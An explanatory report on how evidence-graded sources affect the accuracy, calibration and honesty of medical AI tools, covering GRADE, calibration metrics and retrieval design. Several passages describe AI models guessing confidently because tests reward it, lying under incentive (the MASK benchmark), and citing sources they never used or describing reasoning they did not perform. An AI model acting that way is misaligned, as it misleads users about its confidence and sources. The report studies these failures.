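# Evidence-graded sources and the honesty and calibration of language models

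## Background: honesty, calibration and graded evidence

Some AI systems, called curated tools, answer questions mainly from a selected collection of sources whose evidence experts have rated for strength. Medicine has gone furthest with them because it already produces clinical guidelines and systematic reviews, which are studies that gather and appraise all the research on a question by a set method. General models are language models sold for all purposes, and they answer from their training and often from open web search. The hope is that curated tools give fewer wrong answers than general models, attach better probabilities to their answers, and mislead people less.

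Suppose someone with a cold asks whether zinc will shorten it. One system replies, "Yes, zinc shortens a cold by about two days." Another replies that zinc may shorten it by about two days, but that the Cochrane reviewers who found this rated the evidence as low-certainty, so later research could change the estimate. Both replies use the same figure, from *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold* (2024), a systematic review by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in such reviews. The reviewers pooled eight studies with 972 participants and found an average reduction of 2.37 days (95% interval from half a day to more than four days). Colds in the placebo groups lasted about a week, according to Cochrane's news summary, *inconclusive evidence suggests zinc may slightly shorten common cold*.

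The reviewers rated each finding with GRADE, the most widely used scheme for grading evidence in health care, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. They gave a low rating to the two-day benefit and a moderate rating to the finding that people who take zinc for a cold have more non-serious side effects. So the harm has better support than the benefit, but someone who reads only the flat "yes" wouldn't learn that.

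### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then train further to behave as an assistant. It writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that both the first stage of training and the tests developers use to judge the finished model encourage confident falsehoods, called hallucinations.

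In the first stage, models mainly struggle with facts that follow no pattern. Spelling and grammar recur so often that a model learns them almost perfectly. A little-known person's birthday rarely recurs and can't be worked out from the rest of the text. The model has still learnt what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it produces one with a plausible date. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage, even when the text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because these occur often in the text.

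Later training partly fixes this. But developers compare models by their test scores, and most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right does better on average than abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence or evidence is too weak. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, an answer with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − 3(1 − *c*) points on average. That is above zero only when *c* exceeds 0.75, so the model scores better by abstaining when *c* is below 0.75.

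Retrieval helps with the missing facts by finding documents relevant to a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a retriever *R* that takes a question *q* and a collection of documents *D* and returns a few passages. The model *f* then takes the question and the passages and returns an answer *a* with a confidence *c*.

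$$(a, c) = f(q, R(q, D))$$

Confidence is the probability that the model assigns, in words, numbers or internal scores, to its answer being right. *D* is roughly the open web for a general model with web search, and a selected set of guidelines, reviews and journals for a curated tool. Grading attaches a label to the evidence in that selected set. The model *f* can be the same in both cases.

A model with the zinc review in its input no longer depends on having seen the result many times in training, and it can name a source. But it still has the same incentive to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that their analysis of errors also covers models that search and retrieve. Some questions have no findable answer, and a model can still make one up when the collection contains nothing relevant.

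### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

People who recommend graded sources tend to promise accuracy, calibration and honesty together. Accuracy means being right. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers a system gives with 70% confidence are right. Honesty means not giving a false impression of what one believes or relies on.

A system can be accurate, calibrated or honest without being either of the other two. For example, three chatbots might each answer ten questions about supplements. The first is accurate, with nine right answers, but it reports 50% confidence every time, which is far too low, and it cites a Cochrane review as the basis for each answer when it retrieved none. The second gets only four right but is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 40% confidence on every answer. It tells users that it reached this figure by weighing the trials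 on each question, when it prints 40% whatever the question. The third gets only three right and reports 90% confidence, which is far too high, but it is honest because that figure matches its internal estimate and it tells users that it is answering from training and has looked nothing up.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to define. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it never asserts anything it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because one can check a statement against the world without first settling what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. They also worry that a system could satisfy a rule requiring only honesty by coming to believe the falsehoods that its training rewards.

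In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure what a model believes. They ask it about a fact several times in a neutral way and count a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as writing promotional material, and count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. They argue that many earlier tests of "honesty" measured accuracy, so a model that knew more would look more honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no working definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

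*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the competing definitions of honesty to self-knowledge and self-expression, and some of the definitions it collects include calibration. Separating honesty from calibration is useful in practice because researchers can measure calibration from answers and confidence scores alone, whereas a test of honesty needs some evidence of what the model believes.

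According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent that gives some probability to several answers can interpret a question in more than one way, for example as a request for its best guess or for its probabilities. A system that sees a 60% chance that zinc has a benefit gives an honest best guess when it answers "yes". The same answer misleads someone who wanted to know how likely the benefit is, even if it is true. Evans and colleagues include avoiding misleading true statements in what they call broad truthfulness, along with good calibration and openness about the limits of one's knowledge.

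The part of the definition about what one relies on matters because curated tools cite sources, and a citation implies that the answer came from the source. If a tool writes its answer from training and then looks for a review that matches, the citation misleads the reader about where the answer came from, even if the answer is true and the review is real.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains step by step. Sort *n* answers into *M* groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin *B*<sub>m</sub>, take the gap between the share of right answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf). Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

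$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, use them on yes/no health questions together with a third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Applied to confidence, AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

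$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a system answers ten open-ended questions, giving 90% confidence to five answers, four of them right, and 60% to the other five, two of them right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the high bin and 0.2 in the low bin, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC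 is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The bottom row has a perfect ECE but doesn't show which answers to double-check. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the general form of this trick, which is to replace every top probability with the model's overall average accuracy. ECE then falls to zero, but all information about individual cases is lost. The Brier score and AUROC both reveal the problem, which is a reason to distrust any study that reports ECE alone. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, as Pavlovic shows, and this matters most when a test has few questions.

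ECE can even reward a forecaster for hiding a belief. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, where the probabilities vary at random between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them exactly, practically no two reports are the same. Without wider bins, each report forms its own group with an outcome of either 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least one third. If the forecaster instead says 50% every time, the ECE shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate. With squared error, which the Brier score uses, reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest score on average. But squared error also measures things other than calibration, so the middle row of the table still scores 0.20 with no calibration error.

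Certainty of evidence is a rating of how far one can trust a body of studies on one outcome, and none of these numbers measures it. A model's confidence applies to its own answer, so a curated tool can be 99% confident, and right, that Cochrane's reviewers gave the two-day figure a low rating. A calibration test can score that confidence because anyone can look up the rating. It can't score confidence that zinc shortens colds if that question has no settled answer yet, which may be the case.

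### From the sources to the reader

In 2021, Evans and colleagues listed retrieval from trusted sources as one possible route to truthful AI. Graded evidence adds a way to tell the user how far to trust each finding, and it turns the idea into a chain of seven steps. The zinc question shows how each step can go wrong.

1. Somebody selects the sources. If the collection leaves out Cochrane's reviews, no later step can bring the zinc review back.
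2. Somebody grades the evidence. Reviewers can be too generous or too harsh, and grades age: the zinc review covers studies up to May 2023.
3. The system retrieves passages. It might fetch the finding on preventing colds, where zinc may make little or no difference, when the question was about treating one.
4. The model weighs what it has retrieved. With the low rating in front of it, it might still put 95% on a two-day benefit.
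5. It states the answer and the strength of the evidence. "Zinc shortens colds" drops the rating, even if the model's internal confidence took the rating into account.
6. It cites. The link may lead to a real review that does not support the sentence, or to one that had no influence on the answer.
7. The reader understands. Someone could easily take "low-certainty evidence" to mean that trials have shown zinc to be useless.

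Any of these seven steps can fail while the others work. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would work about 70% of the time (0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.70). This is only a rough guide to how small losses add up, because real steps are not independent and some failures do little damage. A test that only marks answers right or wrong can pass a system that fails at all of the last three steps, because a missing rating, a false citation or a misread label doesn't necessarily make the answer less correct.

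## How evidence is graded and what a grade predicts

A curated tool usually takes its ratings from reviewers and guideline panels, and in health care many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) says that guidance on the method accumulated over 20 years in many separate papers, and that some of it went out of date. In 2025 the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a series of seven papers that restates the essentials.

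In GRADE, reviewers first rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. A guideline panel then decides how strongly to recommend an action, weighing harms, costs and patients' wishes as well as certainty. People call both results "grades", so they are easy to confuse.

### Rating the evidence on one outcome

Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, tells reviewers to specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Does zinc help with colds?" is too vague to rate, so reviewers might ask whether zinc shortens the illness, compared with a placebo, in people who already have a cold. Side effects are a different outcome and need their own rating, which is why Cochrane's reviewers could rate the evidence on zinc's benefit as low and the evidence on its harm as moderate.

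Reviewers then decide which claim they are rating. In Core GRADE, certainty means how sure they can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 2*). The threshold can be zero, in which case the claim is that the treatment has some effect. It can also be the smallest difference patients would consider important.

The choice of which claim to rate can change the rating even when the data stay the same. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital. The pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so reviewers who ask only whether steroids reduce deaths have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision. If they decide that only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 matters,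 the interval crosses that threshold and the rating drops. With a threshold of 5, it doesn't. Reviewers can therefore correctly rate the same trials "high certainty" for one claim and "moderate certainty" for another, so a rating means little unless the claim is stated with it.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because patients who get a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully remove. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for harms that only the treatment could have caused. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. It had no control group, but bowels very rarely perforate on their own, so its evidence on this harm is as good as a rigorous trial's.

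From the starting level, reviewers consider five reasons to rate down:

- risk of bias, where flaws such as missing data or a lack of blinding could have pushed the results in one direction
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, where the 95% interval crosses the threshold
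- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results probably never appeared

Reviewers can lower a grade by two levels for a single reason. For example, they usually do so for imprecision when the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They may also lower the grade when a small sample shows a very large effect, even if the interval crosses no threshold.

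Reviewers have to use judgement on all five. For risk of bias, they sort the studies into low and high risk and look at how much weight each group has in the pooled result. If the high-risk studies have more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the rating. If the low-risk studies have enough weight and the two groups disagree, reviewers use only the low-risk studies and don't lower the rating. Reviewers did this in another analysis of steroids for pneumonia, which looked at length of hospital stay. Steroids shortened the stay by an average of 1 day in three low-risk trials and 4.4 days in six high-risk trials, and the reviewers used the 1-day estimate.

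Reviews differ in how many flaws they require before rating a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding that required one flaw, a review of red meat that required two, and a review of antipsychotics and fractures that required three. They would accept a threshold of one or two, and they doubt anyone will ever find out how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

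Reviewers assessing publication bias have to guess about studies they can't see. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials and three others. A language model that retrieves only published papers will also miss the unpublished trials, even if it reads the papers accurately.

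Reviewers can also raise the grade of evidence from non-randomised studies that have no serious flaws. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the grade one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. Studies of sudden infant death found odds about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would move the evidence from low to moderate.

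The second reason to rate up is that the effect grows with the dose. This pattern can mislead, as when several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. Older GRADE guidance, as *Developing clinical practice guidelines* describes it, also allows rating up when any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Core GRADE leaves out this third reason.

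### An example: cholera vaccines

Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024) applied GRADE in *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, a Cochrane review of five randomised trials with 462,754 participants in Peru, India and Bangladesh. They used GRADE's standard definitions of its four levels of certainty. When certainty is high, the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is probably close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it is probably substantially different.

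These are their results for two doses of a vaccine called Shanchol:

| Follow-up | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Cases prevented | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 | 241,631 | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) | 37% | High |
| 2 years | 2 | 168,540 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) | 64% | Moderate |
| 5 years | 1 | 54,519 | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | 80% | High |

The risk ratio is the risk of cholera in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the placebo group. At two years it is 0.36, so the vaccine prevented 64% of cases (1 − 0.36). The evidence started with a grade of high because both trials were randomised. The reviewers lowered it one level for inconsistency, noting that the trials differed in the size of the effect. The doubt is therefore mainly about how well the vaccine works. The interval runs from 19% to 84% of cases prevented, so every value in it is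 a benefit.

The five-year result comes from a single trial, so its rating couldn't be lowered for inconsistency between trials. A second trial with a different result might have lowered the rating, even though it would have added evidence. The estimates also rise from 37% to 80% over time, which would be strange for a vaccine. A more likely explanation is that different trials contribute to different rows.

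A tool that answers "there is high-certainty evidence that cholera vaccines work" leaves out most of this detail and may attach the rating to the wrong vaccine. The high ratings in the table are for Shanchol, and the reviewers reported that its manufacturer had decided to stop making it by the end of 2023. People who ask about cholera vaccines today may well mean Euvichol, a vaccine of the same type. The reviewers found no trials of Euvichol but considered it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to it because the two produce comparable immune responses. That inference is sensible, but the tool should tell the user that it is an inference.

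### From certainty to a recommendation

In the second stage, a guideline panel makes a recommendation. Under Core GRADE, the recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences of an action clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional (or weak) when the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the main considerations as the benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of evidence, and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity matter most when a panel is deciding for a whole population. The overall certainty rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes the panel considers critical.

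High-certainty evidence doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. Suppose excellent trials show that a drug shortens a cold by three hours and makes one person in five feel sick. The evidence could be rated high certainty for both outcomes, but a panel still wouldn't urge everyone to take the drug.

The reverse case, a strong recommendation on weak evidence, causes more trouble. Core GRADE reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. Earlier GRADE guidance describes five. One is a life-threatening emergency. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* gives the example of vitamin K or plasma for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. Another is a treatment with doubtful benefits and well-established harms, which a panel can strongly advise against. MAGICapp's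 help page for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, describes all five as situations where a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

Panels often make such recommendations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined Ireland's national clinical guidelines, where 151 strong recommendations had a GRADE rating or an entry for "no studies". Only 24 were based on high-certainty evidence and 31 on moderate. The other 96 (64%) were based on low-certainty evidence (18), very low-certainty evidence (60) or no studies at all (18). Some of these may fit one of the five situations, and a strong recommendation can be reasonable when the evidence is poor. But a tool that presented "strongly recommended" as "strongly supported by evidence" would have misled its users about most of the 151.

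Other schemes present the same information differently. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, combines certainty and the size of the net benefit in a single letter. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit. A B can mean either high certainty of a moderate net benefit or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. The main US cardiology societies report a class for the recommendation and a separate level for the evidence.

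| Scheme | Evidence | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRADE | High, moderate, low, very low | Strong or conditional |
| Preventive Services Task Force | High, moderate or low certainty, folded into the letter | A, B, C, D, or I for insufficient evidence |
| US cardiology guidelines | Levels A, B-R, B-NR, C-LD, C-EO | Classes 1, 2a, 2b, 3 |

In the cardiology scheme, a panel can strongly recommend something on the basis of expert opinion (class 1, level C-EO). The letter A describes the strength of the evidence in that scheme, while the Task Force uses it to grade the evidence and the benefit together. If a tool draws on both schemes and prints "grade A" without naming the scheme, its users can't tell which meaning applies.

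### Agreement between raters

Grading involves so much judgement that two careful people could easily rate the same evidence differently. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, measured how often this happens. They asked 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. They report agreement between two raters as a reliability score, where 1 is perfect.

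| | Overall impression | With GRADE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GRADE working group | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The people who knew the method best agreed with each other no more than students did when they relied on impressions, so the improvement seems to come from following the procedure. Some of it may come from a second look at the same evidence, since everyone gave their impressions first. Adding raters raised reliability, to 0.84 with four students and 0.79 with four members of the working group. Letting pairs discuss the evidence and agree on a rating did not help.

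These raters had just done two training exercises, and many of the paper's authors help to develop GRADE. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) reported lower reliability under more ordinary conditions. Thirteen professional reviewers, six of whom had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer, independently rated 160 sets of evidence, with two reviewers rating each set. Their reliability was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.68.

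If two professionals often differ by a level when they grade the same evidence, a curated tool that repeats one published rating is repeating one reasonable opinion. This also affects tests of whether a model can grade evidence itself, because the model's rating may differ from the published one by no more than a second reviewer's would.

### Grades as forecasts

Raters could also agree and still be wrong. One way to check a rating is to treat it as a forecast of how much new trials will change the estimate. New trials should barely change a high-certainty estimate, but should often change a very-low-certainty estimate a lot.

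Gartlehner and colleagues tested this with 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each had more than eight randomised trials and a high rating from the Cochrane reviewers. They cut each one off at earlier points, such as after the first four or six trials, to produce the 160 sets for the professional reviewers to rate. These raters didn't know what the full evidence showed. They rated 17 sets high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 "insufficient", the name for very low in the US version of GRADE that they used.

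The researchers called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. They tried three definitions of "similar". They compared their results with an earlier survey, which asked 208 experts who produce or use systematic reviews what share of estimates at each grade they expected to remain stable. The experts expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to remain stable, and at most 33% of insufficient ones.

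Estimates graded high remained stable less often than the experts expected, at 71% or 76% depending on the definition of stability. Those graded insufficient remained stable more often than expected, at 54% under the strictest definition, and those graded moderate did so about as often as expected. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a C index (the same measure as AUROC) to test how well the grades ranked stable estimates above unstable ones. It was between 0.56 and 0.58, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

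GRADE's labels come without numbers, so the calibration problem is partly due to the numbers the experts supplied. When Gartlehner and colleagues instead used the numbers within the experts' ranges that were closest to the results, calibration became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. A low C index is harder to fix because it depends only on the order of the grades, which stays the same when they are given different numbers.

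These figures have several limitations. Only 17 estimates had a high rating, so they would have met the experts' expectation if two or three more had been stable. All 50 bodies of evidence eventually earned a high rating, which excludes topics where early results looked promising but good evidence never followed. Low-rated claims on those topics may hold up much less often. The final estimates also include the early trials, so some stability is automatic. However, hostility to GRADE is unlikely to explain the results, since two of the investigators belonged to its working group and three had helped write the guidance being tested.

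*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) looked at 150 Cochrane reviews updated with new data between 2016 and 2021. It compared the original and updated estimates for the main outcome and counted how often both the direction and the statistical significance stayed the same.

| Original rating | Reviews | Direction and significance unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 29 | 93% |
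| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty evidence looks much better on this test. This may be partly because the test is easier, since an estimate can change a good deal in size without changing direction or significance. But the sizes of high-rated estimates also held up well, typically changing by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 in the lower three groups.

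Below high, the grades do not follow the expected order, and very low ratings did as well as moderate ones. A vague result that is not significant before or after an update counts as unchanged, which may make the very low group look better than it is. The counts behind the table give a C index of about 0.60, close to what Gartlehner and colleagues found with a different method.

The Brier score gives a sense of how much the ratings help a forecaster. Overall, 113 of the 150 results (75%) were unchanged. A forecaster who gave every review a 75% chance of staying unchanged would have a Brier score of 0.186. Using the rate for each rating would lower the score to 0.176, and knowing only whether the rating was high would lower it to 0.178. So about three-quarters of the modest improvement comes from separating high ratings from the rest. These forecasts have an advantage because their rates come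 from the same reviews they predict.

Neither study measures truth directly. If every trial of a drug has the same flaw, new trials with that flaw will keep producing the same wrong answer, so the estimate will look stable. Reviewers lower a grade for risk of bias to warn of this problem, but a test of stability would not count the warning as correct.

### Practices that trials overturned

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, started from medical practices rather than evidence ratings. They searched for medical reversals in the randomised trials published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. A medical reversal is a practice already in use that a trial found to be no better than an earlier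 or lesser standard of care.

Of 3,017 trials, 1,644 tested an established practice, and 415 of these had negative results. The researchers searched for systematic reviews that contradicted the trials and dropped 19 cases, which left 396 reversals, or 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested an established practice. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

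Some of the overturned practices had been recommended by the kind of source that a curated tool relies on. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although few trials had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. A trial with about 2,500 such patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5% of those who wore them and 1% of those who didn't. The American and British colleges of obstetricians supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke early but after at least 34 weeks of pregnancy, mainly to protect the baby from infection. A trial found that immediate delivery did not clearly reduce infections and that more babies had trouble breathing after it.

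"Established" in this catalogue means that doctors were using a practice, and many practices spread on thin evidence, so 24% is not the share of well-supported medicine that turns out to be wrong. The evidence for the stockings, for example, was indirect, which is one of GRADE's reasons to rate evidence down. Researchers also tend to run trials where they have doubts, and editors at leading journals like surprising results. Some reversals are firmer than others. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of them and were inconclusive on 28%, and the rest had no systematic review.

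The catalogue therefore provides little evidence about whether high ratings fail, but better evidence against treating a guideline's endorsement as a substitute for a rating. In 2008, a tool restricted to official guidelines would have recommended the stockings and cited a real source. To warn users, it would also have needed the rating for the certainty of the evidence.

### Why a grade is not a probability

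A model can't reliably convert ratings into probabilities, such as 95% for high and 30% for low, because a rating applies to a body of evidence, and several claims with different probabilities can draw on the same evidence. For example, the evidence that zinc affects the length of a cold has a single rating, which is low. Zinc is more likely to shorten colds at all than to shorten them by at least two days, and less likely still to shorten them by at least four, so no single probability could be right for all three claims.

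A model can also be 99% confident, and right, that the evidence on zinc is weak. The model errs if it applies that 99% to the claim that zinc shortens colds, or if the low rating makes it less confident about what the review concluded.

The most common mistake is probably to read "insufficient evidence" as "no effect". GRADE distinguishes the two. In the standard wording that *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* reproduces, a treatment with high-certainty evidence of no important effect makes "little to no difference". When certainty is very low, reviewers write that they are uncertain whether the treatment changes the outcome, whatever the estimate. The Task Force gives a service a D when it has at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. It gives an I when it can't tell, so an I doesn't establish that a test "doesn't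 work".

An invented example puts a price on both mistakes. Suppose a tool answers many questions where the claim has a low rating, and 60% of these claims eventually prove right. If the tool states the probability *q* every time and the true rate is *p*, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right-hand side, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.24 here, and the tool can't avoid it without more information about individual claims. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong number.

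| Stated probability | How the tool treats a low rating | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Uses the true rate | 0.24 |
| 95% | Ignores it | 0.36 |
| 30% | Takes it to mean "probably false" | 0.33 |

Taking a low rating to mean "probably false" hurts calibration almost as much as ignoring the rating. A general model that confidently repeats weak findings and a cautious curated tool that dismisses them could therefore be about equally badly calibrated, although the tool sounds more responsible.

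The example assumes that the 60% is known, but nobody knows that figure for real claims. The closest figures are stability rates, such as the 65% for low-rated results in the Cochrane updates. These give only the chance that the next update will agree with the last one.

A model could make better predictions by using the reasons for a grade than by applying one rate to each grade. In the Cochrane updates, results were unchanged in 93% of reviews with no limitation in the evidence, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The rate fell with each additional limitation, but it did not fall consistently from higher to lower grades. The type of limitation should matter too. An imprecise estimate could be wrong in either direction, whereas an estimate from unblinded trials is more likely to be too favourable. Reviewers record these reasons in the footnotes of their tables, so a tool that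 retrieves only the grade misses some of the most useful information.

Background knowledge also affects how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose two claims are both rated low, and each rests on a small trial of the same size. The first is that a drug with proven benefits in adults also works in 17-year-olds, and the second is that a remedy with no plausible way of working is effective. Most doctors would rightly think the first more likely to be true, but GRADE has no step that adds this kind of knowledge to the rating.

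A model may have good grounds for estimating that a particular low-rated claim is 60% likely to be true. But if a tool prints "60% likely (Cochrane, low certainty)", readers will assume that the Cochrane reviewers calculated the 60%, when they gave only the rating and the model supplied the number. Misleading readers about the source of the estimate would be dishonest even if the 60% were perfectly calibrated.

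## Restricting retrieval to graded sources

A rating helps a curated tool only if the tool finds the rated evidence. Restricting the search to strong sources makes the collection smaller, but the tool still has to pick out a few relevant passages, and the model still has to use them.

### From a question to an answer

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. Developers choose a collection of documents and split each one into passages. A small model converts every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system converts each question in the same way and adds the few passages with the closest embeddings to the language model's input. The language model then writes an answer from them.

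Suppose the collection includes Cochrane's zinc review and someone asks, "is zinc worth taking for a cold?" Some systems first rewrite the question as a search, such as "zinc compared with placebo, length of illness, adults with a common cold". The search may return the result on treating colds, the result on preventing them and some background on zinc, since all three mention zinc and colds. A second model, a reranker, can then read each passage alongside the question and reorder the results. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so systems usually do it only for the top search results.

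Even splitting the documents into passages can separate a result from its rating. If the two-day benefit is in one passage and the words "low certainty" are in the next, the model may receive only the first.

Restricting the collection also doesn't stop the model from using what it learnt in training. Kim and colleagues gave two models 16 passages per question and asked them to cite their sources. About 10% of the references from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 38% of those from Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B were to something outside those passages.

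### What the products disclose

OpenEvidence, a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, lists content from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals. Cochrane announced in March 2026 that its publisher, Wiley, would license Cochrane's systematic reviews to the company. An earlier feature, described in OpenEvidence's *New feature why was this source cited*, labels sources as highly relevant, from a top journal or new. These labels don't show how certain the evidence is, and a new study in a top journal can easily be small.

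In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which shows a letter grade for the strength of the evidence behind an answer. OpenEvidence (2026) says that formal ratings exist for only a fraction of clinicians' questions, so the feature produces its own with a method that builds on GRADE. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, outlined the method in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the study designs, how well the sources agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply to the question.

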